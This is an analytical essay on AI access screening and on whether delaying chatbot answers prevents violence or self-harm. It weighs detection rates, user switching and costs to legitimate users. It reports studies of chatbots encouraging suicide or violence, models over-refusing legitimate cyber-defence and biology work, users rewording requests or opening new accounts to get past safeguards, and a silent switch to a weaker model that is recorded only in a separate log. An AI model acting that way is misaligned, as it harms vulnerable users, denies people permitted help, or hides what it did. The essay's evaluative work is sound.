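OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the screening checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of biological research on Claude that could have helped someone develop weapons. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the users were researchers, and the company banned accounts in response. Checking users' professions would not necessarily have stopped them, because qualifications don't show what a scientist intends to do.

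The cases therefore support the later stage, in which a company monitors how people use the model and revokes access. Identification strengthens this stage because somebody who has shown a passport cannot easily open another account after a ban, and may decide not to try. Nobody knows how many attackers this deters. Neither company has published evidence that its programme reduced attacks, and the best support for the idea still comes from handgun permits, which involve a different product and the police.

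### Anonymity

The most direct drawback of these checks is the loss of privacy. OpenAI's identity process includes a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data unless their organisation has an exemption. A researcher who studies the spyware her own government uses against dissidents may reasonably not want a foreign company to hold her passport details and a record of her questions.

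The companies can answer that nobody has to apply, because the ordinary models remain available and Anthropic says they are enough for reviewing code and fixing known flaws. Anthropic is also developing a system that could reduce the exposure by running its safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, though it is meant for organisations and would not help a lone researcher. A trusted outside body could confirm that someone is a qualified professional without passing on their name. But if identification is what deters planners, more anonymity means less deterrence, unless that body can reveal the name after serious misuse.

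### People outside rich institutions

Independent researchers find many software flaws, but they cannot apply for the higher tier at either company. OpenAI's biology programmes exclude individuals altogether, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Even people who qualify may have nowhere to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a forum thread from mid-2026, a developer using Claude through the coding tool Cursor complained that Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, which had no application process. Anthropic has since added a way for customers of such platforms to apply, if the platform takes part.

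The lower tiers are fairly open. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts bug hunters and volunteers who maintain free software, on a cheap plan and with a two-day target. In biology there is also a safety reason to favour institutions, because one with a safety officer is less likely to have an accident. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that AI may increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but work at the margins of normal safety rules.

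That reply is only partly convincing, because a small laboratory that can't get advice from the best model may do the experiment anyway, with worse advice. It would be better to let a university or public health agency vouch for such laboratories and supervise them. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes an offer of advanced models to vetted developers of biological defences. This may help some smaller teams, but they must still pass OpenAI's vetting.

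### Who decides

AI companies mostly make their own rules about who gets access, whereas a state that refuses a gun permit has to follow a law, and the applicant can go to court. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. As more security work comes to depend on these models, a refusal could leave a small firm unable to compete.

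Governments also influence who gets access, which does not always help applicants. Export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. An applicant outside the US, such as a hospital in Brazil, has no vote in the government's decision or Anthropic's.

Competition reduces the problem, as it did for the researcher whom OpenAI rejected and Anthropic accepted. But it also weakens the safeguard, because a dangerous applicant can apply to other companies too. An appeal to a person outside the original review would help honest applicants without giving dangerous ones another company to try. The companies could also give reasons for most refusals, withholding only details that would help someone cheat, and publish how often they refuse applicants and how often appeals succeed.

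## How much harm a delay in an AI assistant could prevent

Nobody has measured whether delaying an AI assistant's answers prevents violence or self-harm, but a rough calculation can show what the answer depends on. Take 100 serious harms in which the person consulted an assistant beforehand. The estimate multiplies probabilities, as the four-step argument for delay did, and adds the chance that the assistant detects the danger:

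share of harm prevented = impulsive share × chance of detection × chance that the wait outlasts the urge × chance that the person does not go elsewhere

Suppose that 40 percent of the harms are impulsive, that the assistant detects 80 percent of those, and that the other two chances are 50 percent each. All four figures are assumptions. With these figures, the delay would prevent 8 of the 100 harms (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08).

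Halving any factor halves the result, but some factors are much more uncertain than others. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the rest at their starting values. The low and high values are guesses informed by the evidence in the rest of this section.

| Factor | Starting value | Low and high values | Harms prevented per 100 | If the factor were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is impulsive | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 2 to 12 | 20 |
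| Assistant detects the danger | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 3 to 9.5 | 10 |
| Wait outlasts the urge | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 3.2 to 12.8 | 16 |
| Person does not go elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.6 to 12.8 | 16 |

Whether people go elsewhere matters most because that factor has the widest range. Perfect detection would raise the number of prevented harms only from eight to ten. The delay would prevent fewer than one harm in a thousand if all four factors took their low values, and about 36 in a hundred if all four took their high values.

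### How many of these harms are impulsive?

In its April 2026 analysis of AB 1988, the California bill on pausing chatbots, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 18 cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. Many of the allegations come from lawsuits, and cases that reach a court or a newspaper are not a random sample. The table sorts the cases by how long the person's chatbot use or planning reportedly lasted. The durations for the Belgian case and one of the teenagers come from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026).

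| Time course | Number of cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | A man in Texas whose final conversation lasted four hours |
| Weeks | 1 | A man in Belgium who talked to a companion chatbot for six weeks |
| Months | 6 | Three teenagers and a woman of 29 who died by suicide, a school attack in Finland and a mass shooting in Canada |
| Not stated | 10 | Five involving self-harm or suicide and five involving violence or threats |

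Even the Texas case does not seem to have begun that night. His family's suit is one of seven that Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a legal group acting for the plaintiffs, helped file against OpenAI. The group says all seven people started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork or recipes and came to rely on ChatGPT emotionally over time. Three of the other six people are among the ten cases with no stated duration. Another of the ten is a man in Pennsylvania who threatened 11 women and allegedly treated ChatGPT as his therapist and best friend, which also suggests long use.

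None of the 18 cases clearly resembles the man who quarrels with his brother and asks one question the same night. If only the Texas case counts as impulsive, then one in eight of the cases with a known time course was impulsive. Using that share instead of 0.4 lowers the estimate of harms prevented from 8 to 2.5.

However, the list probably leaves out many quick cases. Months of messages give a lawyer or journalist plenty to work with, but nobody may ever notice a single question asked an hour before an assault. Long use can also end in a sudden decision. The Texas man's last conversation lasted four hours, and an interruption could have come at any point in it.

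Studies of suicide attempts in general suggest a much higher share. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* covers 2,274 Japanese patients for whom the timing was known. About 60 percent made the attempt on the day their suicidal thoughts began, 22 percent within the following week and 19 percent later. Means Matter's *When?*, a page from a Harvard suicide prevention campaign, reports that 71 percent of the people interviewed in Houston acted within an hour of deciding.

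These figures support a value of about 0.6 for suicide, though not necessarily among people who consult a chatbot first. No comparable figure exists for violence. The Finnish attacker allegedly planned for six months, so a one-night wait would have made little difference to him. But fights between relatives, which attract far less attention than school attacks, are more likely to be impulsive.

### Can an assistant recognise the danger?

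*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots recognise suicidal users. Researchers from Singapore's media development authority and the research organisation FAR.AI had an AI model play people in crisis in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Half of the conversations concerned suicidal thoughts and half an explicit plan. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the chatbots recognised the risk and counted harmful behaviours, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging contact with other people.

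| Product, as of May to July 2026 | Risk fully recognised: thoughts | Risk fully recognised: plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |

Recognition of risk fell in several products when the danger was greater. The scoring may explain part of this drop. A conversation normally counted as fully recognised if the chatbot responded to the seriousness of the risk in at least 60 percent of the risky turns. But missing a single message about a plan lowered the score, and this penalty could only affect conversations that included a plan. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured GPT-5.5.

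A detection rate of 0.8 is therefore reasonable for a leading assistant when someone talks about suicide at length. For the Character.AI characters, the rate would be closer to 0.2 at the planning stage, which would reduce the estimate to 2 harms in 100.

Grok recognised the risk in 85 percent of conversations overall but still behaved harmfully in most of them. This failure to act on a recognised risk matters less for a delay than for an ordinary reply, because software can impose a wait as soon as it detects danger, whatever the model would have written.

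#### Intent to harm someone else

Violent intent seems harder to identify than suicidal intent. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used an AI model to flag users' suicidal and violent statements, then checked every flagged message by hand. The model was right about 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal (85 percent) and 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent (62 percent). The researchers could not read every message, so they don't know how many the model missed.

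*AICompanionBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 20 models as judges of real conversations with companion chatbots, and they did worst when the intent was implicit, as with manipulation and aggression. The models wrongly labelled between 3 percent and about 90 percent of harmless conversations as harmful, so a high detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is also known.

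Sometimes intent also becomes clear only when several conversations are read together. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. If a man described a violent quarrel at ten in the evening and asked a question in a new chat at one in the morning, the system could use such a note to connect the question with his anger.

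In difficult test conversations, OpenAI's changes improved the rate of safe responses by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm but only 16 percent for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, the rate improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so an improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave very different numbers of people undetected.

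By October OpenAI was using detection results more widely. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ChatGPT would become more cautious with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. OpenAI also said it had referred more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026. This count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous users there were.

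#### Impulsive users give less warning

The estimate assumes that an assistant detects impulsive users as often as other users, but it probably detects them less often. An assistant has hundreds of chances to notice warning signs in someone who confides in it for months, but it may get only one question from someone who has just become furious. In the Japanese study, patients who attempted suicide on the day their thoughts began were more likely to have consulted nobody beforehand.

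Suppose the assistant detects all 60 of the non-impulsive harms but only half of the 40 impulsive ones. It still detects 80 percent overall, but the delay now prevents 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 harms instead of 8. A company could report a high detection rate and still miss many of the users whom a delay could help.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) analysed 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that signs of psychological risk tended to recur from one reply to the next. One sign alone was weak evidence of harm, but repeated signs were stronger evidence. A system that waits for the second or third sign before imposing a delay will make fewer mistakes, but it may act after an impulsive user has already got an answer and left.

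A designer must choose how widely to apply a delay, as the case of the man who is furious with his brother shows. He is acting on impulse, so the first factor is 1. Suppose an overnight wait has an 80 percent chance of outlasting his anger, and there is a 50 percent chance that he won't look elsewhere. If the assistant delays only people who sound angry, and has a 10 percent chance of noticing his anger, the delay has a 4 percent chance of preventing the harm. If it delays nearly everyone who asks that question, and so catches him 90 percent of the time, the chance rises to 36 percent, but the chemist and the novelist must also wait until morning.

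### How long would the wait have to be?

A company can control the length of the wait more directly than anything else in the estimate. Phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues give some idea of what a given length would achieve. Among participants who seldom felt any intent to kill themselves, a quarter of the 67 recorded episodes of intent lasted ten minutes or less, half were over within about 50 minutes, and three-quarters were over within about two and a half hours.

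On these figures, the assumed value of 0.5 corresponds to a wait of about 50 minutes. The 20-minute pause in the first version of AB 1988 would have outlasted between a quarter and a half of the episodes. The researchers left out episodes that continued overnight, so the true proportions may be lower. The figures concern suicidal intent, not anger.

A longer wait may not prevent more harm, because it also gives people more time and reason to look elsewhere. Suppose that extending the wait from 50 minutes to a whole night raised the chance of outlasting the urge from 0.5 to 0.8, but lowered the chance that the person does not look elsewhere from 0.5 to 0.3. The estimate would be 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.077, slightly lower than for the 50-minute wait, and every legitimate user would wait several hours longer.

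### If the answer is a few seconds away elsewhere

A delay in an AI assistant may prevent little harm if the person can open a new tab and get the same information from another source. How much it prevents depends on where the person turns instead.

A search engine is the easiest alternative to an AI assistant for finding a simple fact, since nearly everyone already uses one. It is a poorer substitute for advice about a particular situation, because the person has to find suitable pages, judge them and combine the information. These steps also add friction, although search engines that write AI answers remove much of it.

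Many people already have a second AI assistant on their phone, and switching to it loses little except the conversation history. Running an open-weight model takes more effort for someone who has never done it on their own computer, and a person in a rage is unlikely to start learning how. But someone who has already installed one faces no delay. Some websites also host open-weight models for anyone to use, which makes them as easy to reach as any other rival.

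The evidence that people often don't look for alternatives comes mainly from outside AI. Many people did not seem to switch to another suicide method when Britain made household gas less poisonous or when US states made gun buyers wait. Users of the app one sec often gave up on opening another app rather than wait six seconds.

But switching was harder in the gas and firearm examples than it is between two chatbots. Someone who can't buy a gun today may need hours to find one elsewhere, and waiting-period laws still had less effect near the borders of states without them. Unlike a furious man, the one sec users had chosen to be interrupted. The value of 0.5 could easily be too high for short factual questions.

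The Canadian case, in which a banned user opened a second account, shows the risk of relying on one company's controls. OpenAI's systems had flagged messages about gun violence, and the company closed the first account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. Detection worked, at least at first, but closing the account did not keep the person off ChatGPT, let alone other assistants. However, this person had months to find a way back, and someone acting on impulse would not.

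A delay may send fewer people to other sources than a refusal would, because a person who expects an answer at eight in the morning has some reason to wait, while a person who has been refused can only give up or try elsewhere. Researchers could test this with harmless requests by giving volunteers an immediate answer, a delayed answer or a refusal and recording, with their consent, what they open next. AI companies can't learn this from their own data because they can't distinguish users who give up from users who move to a competitor.

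The limits OpenAI announced in October include giving less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when other websites have the information. OpenAI evidently believes that a safeguard can be worthwhile even if other sources don't adopt it, but its judgement doesn't prove that the policy works.

#### Switching to a worse assistant

The estimate starts with 100 harms that would have happened without a delay, so it leaves out new harms to people who would otherwise have been safe but switch assistants because of the delay. The results from Liao and colleagues suggest that this omission could matter. Someone in distress who leaves Claude Sonnet 5 because of a delay and opens Grok 4.3 moves from a product that behaved harmfully at least five times in 10 percent of conversations to one that did so in 83 percent.

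Suppose an assistant delays 1,000 distressed users, of whom 10 would have harmed themselves, and the delay prevents two of those harms. If half of the other 990 switch to a worse chatbot, and the switch leads one in 250 of them to self-harm, about two new harms cancel the benefit. These numbers are invented, and the simulations did not measure effects on real people. But the example illustrates why a delay for suicidal users needs more caution than a delay for someone asking how to hurt another person. Most people with suicidal thoughts will not act on them, and a careful assistant may be helping.

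### Encouragement, planning and company

The objection that information is available elsewhere also does not apply to the many alleged harms that involve something other than supplying information. In the cases that the Assembly committee lists, chatbots allegedly reinforced a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, helped the Finnish attacker structure his plan, and gave the man in Pennsylvania justifications for his behaviour towards the women he threatened. A delay interrupts such responses too, and a search engine is a weak replacement for them.

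Encouragement may be the most important factor, because it can keep a hot state going. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged or assisted users' violent thoughts within the next few messages in 33 percent of cases and discouraged them in 17 percent. (One sentence of the paper gives 17 percent as the rate of encouragement, but that seems to be a slip, since the chart and introduction both give a third.) Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers deliberately recruited people who had been harmed, so newer assistants may do better with ordinary users.

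A chatbot's replies can also get worse as a conversation continues. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that, on average, concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn across 810 simulated conversations. Some conversations recovered after a bad start, and others stayed safe throughout. An interruption would help most when a conversation is getting worse, even if the user already has all the information they want.

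Help with planning is different because a plan remains useful after the assistant writes it. Delaying that help matters only if the person would otherwise act before the wait ends, or would lose interest while waiting.

Companionship is the hardest thing to replace elsewhere. All 19 people in the chat-log study expressed affection for their chatbot, and some carried out elaborate rituals to preserve "their" version of it between sessions. A rival assistant may have the same facts but lacks the shared history. People this attached may be less likely to get around a delay by switching assistants, but they may also suffer more from the delay. When users in the study expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 percent of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10 percent, so a pause would have cut off good replies more often than bad ones.

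The balance was reversed for violent thoughts, so the case for a pause is stronger when a user is threatening somebody else. The case is also stronger for companion apps than for the more careful general assistants. In simulations by Liao and colleagues, 71 percent of companion-app conversations about a suicide plan included replies that glorified suicide, moved the person closer to acting or gave harmful instructions.

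Yet the Character.AI characters, whose replies most needed interrupting, fully recognised the danger in fewer than three in ten of those conversations, so a pause that relied on the chatbot to recognise danger would rarely have started. A separate detector could trigger the pause more reliably, but a company with a good detector could also use it to transfer the conversation to a safer model, which would protect the user without leaving them to wait alone.

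## What delays and added steps cost legitimate users

The estimate that a delay might prevent eight of every 100 serious harms leaves out the effect on users who were never going to hurt anybody. Nearly all of an assistant's users are in this group, so even a low error rate makes many of them wait.

Suppose an assistant receives one million requests, of which 100 would lead to serious harm. A detector that catches 80 percent of the dangerous requests delays 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, it delays 9,999 legitimate requests, about 125 for each dangerous one it catches. If the delay prevents eight of those 80 harms, about 1,250 legitimate requests have to wait for each harm prevented.

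| Length of the wait | Total waiting by legitimate users | Waiting per harm prevented, if the delay prevents eight |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 167 hours | 21 hours |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 hours | 417 hours |
| One day | 239,976 hours (27 years) | 29,997 hours (3.4 years) |

The last column makes the shortest wait look better than it is. The figure of eight harms prevented assumed a wait that outlasts half of all urges, which would take about 50 minutes. If a one-minute wait outlasted one urge in 20, it would prevent less than one harm, at a rate of about 208 hours of waiting per harm prevented.

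An hour's delay doesn't always waste the user's time, since a novelist, for example, can work on another chapter while waiting. It matters more whether the wait injures anyone. The delay does more harm than good if, in more than one of every 1,250 legitimate requests it holds up, it causes a harm as serious as the one it is meant to prevent.

The next table gives the number of legitimate requests delayed per harm prevented. Only the base rate and the error rate vary.

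| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | 10 dangerous requests per million | 100 per million | 1,000 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 125 | 12 |
| 1% | 12,500 | 1,250 | 125 |
| 5% | 62,500 | 6,250 | 624 |

A delay therefore burdens legitimate users much less on a topic where danger is fairly common than across all of an assistant's traffic. A filter's error rate on harmless requests matters as much as the base rate, and it can't be inferred from the detection rate. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of two freely available filters on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98 percent of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4 percent of the harmless clinical ones, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3 percent. At those rates, Llama Guard would delay about 64,000 of every million harmless requests, and ShieldGemma about 13,000. The filters would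 probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary traffic, which is mostly recipes, spreadsheets and the like.

### Who would have to wait

The 9,999 requests come mostly from people whose legitimate questions sound dangerous. Nurses and people calling a poison centre ask about overdoses, security staff ask how an attack works, and novelists and researchers ask about both. A father who has found an alarming message on his daughter's phone may type the same words as she did. A woman planning to leave a violent partner may ask how somebody could track her phone, and the partner might ask the same question.

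If the 9,999 requests came from 1,000 users, each user would wait about ten times on average. High-stakes conversations may also be delayed more often because they tend to be longer. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 249,834 conversations with Claude, found that conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. If every turn had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 12 percent of the high-stakes conversations would have at least one delay, compared with about 6 percent of the others.

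### Emergencies

In an emergency, an answer can become useless within minutes. Suppose one in 100 wrongly delayed requests comes from someone in an emergency, and the delay causes serious harm in a tenth of those cases. The delay would then cause about ten serious harms while preventing eight. Both rates are invented, but neither seems absurd for a detector that reacts to words such as "overdose".

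Someone whose child has swallowed something should usually phone a poison centre or an ambulance, and an assistant can give that advice at once without judging anyone's intent. A delay could do more harm here than a refusal, because a parent who expects an answer in 20 minutes may wait for it, while a parent who gets a refusal is more likely to phone. But advice to phone for help is no use to a nurse who is already treating the patient.

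A delay can endanger a woman with a violent partner, just as a waiting period can endanger a gun buyer who urgently needs protection. She may have only an hour before her partner comes home. If the assistant sends its answer the next morning, the notification may appear while he is holding her phone.

Computer security has emergencies too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused or watered down 12.2 percent of these legitimate requests. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests to strengthen a system's defences and 34.3 percent for requests to analyse malicious software, but zero for requests to read activity logs, which involve little of an attacker's vocabulary. The three models date from 2024, so current ones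 may do better. The study measured refusals, but a delay triggered by the same vocabulary would also hold up defenders during an attack.

A single waiting period for all high-risk topics would cause harm of its own. A night might be about right for someone in a rage, but it is far too long for someone who needs help with a poisoning. It would also interrupt every virologist who asks about their work, without stopping anyone who spends months planning an attack.

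### How often leading models block harmless requests

AI companies rarely delay answers on purpose, so the closest measurements are of requests that models wrongly refuse or filters wrongly block. The results depend heavily on which requests the testers choose and whether they include the filters in the test.

In Anthropic's tests, its models refused few harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but the tests left out the classifiers that screen real users' requests. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model refused none of these requests when developers used it directly and 0.34 percent on the consumer site. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 percent and 1.54 percent, respectively. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless cyber security work.

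Classifiers can account for most of the harmless requests that are wrongly turned away. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports classifier blocks and model refusals separately on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. A classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. Older tests of wrongful refusal have become too easy to reveal much, but on the newer FalseReject test, models still refused between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of harmless prompts.

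Those prompts are deliberately difficult, so they overstate what ordinary users experience. Anthropic reported that when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some of those interruptions were intended, because the safeguards also covered legitimate work that an attacker could misuse. But if one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the safeguards interrupted 5 percent of all sessions, at most one in 500 interruptions would involve a dangerous user.

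Biologists see the widest differences between models. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 research prompts about designing proteins. A third were benign prompts about ordinary human proteins, and the rest concerned increasingly dangerous organisms and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6 percent to 94.9 percent. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and to reach it must have refused more than four in five of the benign prompts.

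Refusing more often did not make a model better at telling benign prompts from sensitive ones. Weidener and colleagues scored each model as its refusal rate on the most sensitive prompts minus its rate on benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without refusing more of the sensitive prompts. But even the sensitive prompts described legitimate research, so a high score does not prove that a model refused the right people.

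Companies have often accepted more false alarms for more safety. Anthropic said Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. The company has since reduced some of the disruption to legitimate users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

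The extra safety checks on OpenAI's Astra models are closer to a deliberate delay. *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that they can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", including long tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security. If a monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, but did not say how often legitimate users would encounter it.

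### Do people leave?

Interruptions probably drive some users away, though the evidence is weak. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. His business benefits when customers use several models, and he gave no numbers.

Shao and colleagues found obstacles in about half of the conversations they studied, mostly misunderstandings and limits on what the model could do rather than deliberate safeguards. In 78.7 percent of those conversations, users actively tried to get past the obstacle, for example by correcting the model or rewording the request. Some tried to get past refusals by claiming urgency or authority. Because the study relied on conversation records, it could not track users who left for a competitor's assistant, which is what a company considering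 a delay most needs to know about.

A model that is more convenient for biologists may also be less careful. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 refused only 0.6 percent of the prompts. But when the researchers tested models on 15 requests that any careful model should refuse, five times each, DeepSeek refused once in 75 attempts, while all four Claude models refused every time. A researcher who switches from Claude to DeepSeek to avoid interruptions does no harm by asking legitimate questions, but if many switch, Anthropic's safeguards cover less of the field and the company has a commercial reason to weaken them.

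### Sludge and unequal burdens

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for excessive or unjustified friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to, such as a benefit form so long that eligible families give up. In *Sludge Audits* (2020), he proposed that institutions measure how much sludge they impose. Even a well-intended safety delay can become sludge. People with more time and patience are more likely to get through it, and a determined attacker may have more of both than an exhausted relative.

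Some added steps are much harder for disabled people. A person with limited movement in their hands might be unable to hold down four keys, as one of Chen and Gero's chatbots required, or hold a button for up to a minute, as Joshi and Vogel's design required. A minimum word count that barely slows a fast typist can take several minutes for someone who types with their eyes.

Language may matter too. A person writing in a second language may phrase a harmless question bluntly, or fail to explain a purpose that would have kept the detector from flagging it. Anthropic's refusal rates combine seven languages, which can hide large differences between them. If each language had the same number of prompts, Sonnet 5 could have refused nearly 11 percent in one language and none in the other six, and its overall rate would still be 1.54 percent.

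Identity checks exclude people without documents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, notes that not all adults have a government ID. It also says that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. Many of these people have no good doctor they can phone when an assistant makes them wait.

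#### What human reviewers would read

A company could have staff review flagged requests and release the harmless ones early. In the worked example, they would read 10,079 requests, 99.2 percent of them from people who had done nothing wrong. Those requests would include questions about illness, abuse and suicidal relatives, so the privacy objection to the PAUSE Act would apply here too, however quickly staff reviewed them.

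Even automated checks can require a company to keep more data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to Axios, Anthropic has since offered businesses protections that it considers equivalent to keeping no data, while still policing misuse. That offer would not cover a patient using a consumer account.

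### Delay, refusal or partial answer

An assistant that suspects danger can also refuse, or give a safe partial answer, which leaves out the part most useful for causing harm. To compare the costs, let k be the share of the full answer's value that remains after the wait, and s the share of the user's need that the partial answer meets. If the user has no other source, the losses are:

- refusal: 1
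- delay: 1 − k
- partial answer: 1 − s
- partial answer now and the rest after the wait: (1 − s) × (1 − k)

A delay therefore loses the user less value than a refusal whenever the answer will still be worth something later. It loses more than a partial answer when k is smaller than s, meaning that waiting reduces the answer's value more than leaving something out does. The table gives illustrative figures for a one-day wait.

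| User | k | s | Loss from a refusal | Loss from a delay | Loss from a partial answer | Loss from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist checking a plot | 0.95 | 0.5 | 100% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Researcher planning next month's work | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Worried relative | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Nurse with a patient | 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

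The novelist and the researcher do better with a delay than with a partial answer, because they need details and are in no hurry. The relative and the nurse mostly need advice on how to help, which is rarely the dangerous part of an answer, so a partial answer suits them better. The model leaves out the parent who waits for an answer instead of phoning for help. A delay is worse than a refusal for that parent.

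The difference between a delay and a refusal can be especially large when a software agent is doing the work. Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal at any step of a multi-step automated research process ends the whole process. An agent working overnight could wait 20 minutes and still finish by morning.

A refusal may prevent more harm than a delay because users can't wait it out. With the earlier figures, it would prevent 16 impulsive harms instead of eight (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16). But that result depends on half of the people refused not going elsewhere. If the refusal reduced that share to a quarter, it would prevent only eight harms, the same as the delay, and burden legitimate users much more.

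If the missing part is hard to find elsewhere, a partial answer protects against people who plan ahead as well as impulsive people, because neither can get the rest by waiting. A delay makes sense only for information that a company would give to any calm adult.

Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model is a form of partial answer, and users may not notice that they are getting less. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Users know when they are made to wait, but a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may take a weaker model's mistake for the best answer available.

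### Making a delay cheaper

#### Narrower triggers

Anthropic's retrained biology classifier reduced interruptions by about 85 percent. The same reduction in the worked example would lower the number of wrongly delayed requests from 9,999 to about 1,500, or 187 per harm prevented. A narrower trigger may also miss some dangerous requests. If it caught 60 of them instead of 80, the delay would prevent six harms and affect 250 legitimate requests per harm prevented, still only a fifth of the original ratio.

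*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle risky biology, contrasts developers who refuse broad categories with those who allow more and risk revealing the most dangerous information. A trigger that responds to specific dangerous details would partly avoid both problems. OpenAI also narrows its safeguards by user. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. That spares most users the extra refusals, but the company may never have flagged someone who acts on impulse.

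#### Exemptions

An assistant could exempt certain kinds of emergency help from delays without checking who is asking. It could always give immediate advice on treating a poisoning, stopping a break-in or getting away from a violent partner, even if other details had to wait. The rule would still need care, because instructions that help someone find a tracker on their phone may also help the person who put it there.

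Exempting people who state a good reason is less reliable. In the cyber defence competition, models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 percent of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention and tried again, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the explanation itself seems to have made refusal more likely. Anthropic found the opposite problem in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Depending on the model, asking for a purpose may therefore lead to more refusals for honest users or more help for dishonest ones.

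#### Waiting once

Users could face a delay only the first time they ask about a sensitive topic, as British crypto customers do before their first investment with each firm. A toxicologist who asks 200 flagged questions a year would wait one day instead of 200. As with staged access, though, someone who completed the wait while calm would face no delay if they later asked in a rage. The exemption could expire after some months without use, so that it mainly helps people who ask about the topic regularly.

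#### Help during the wait

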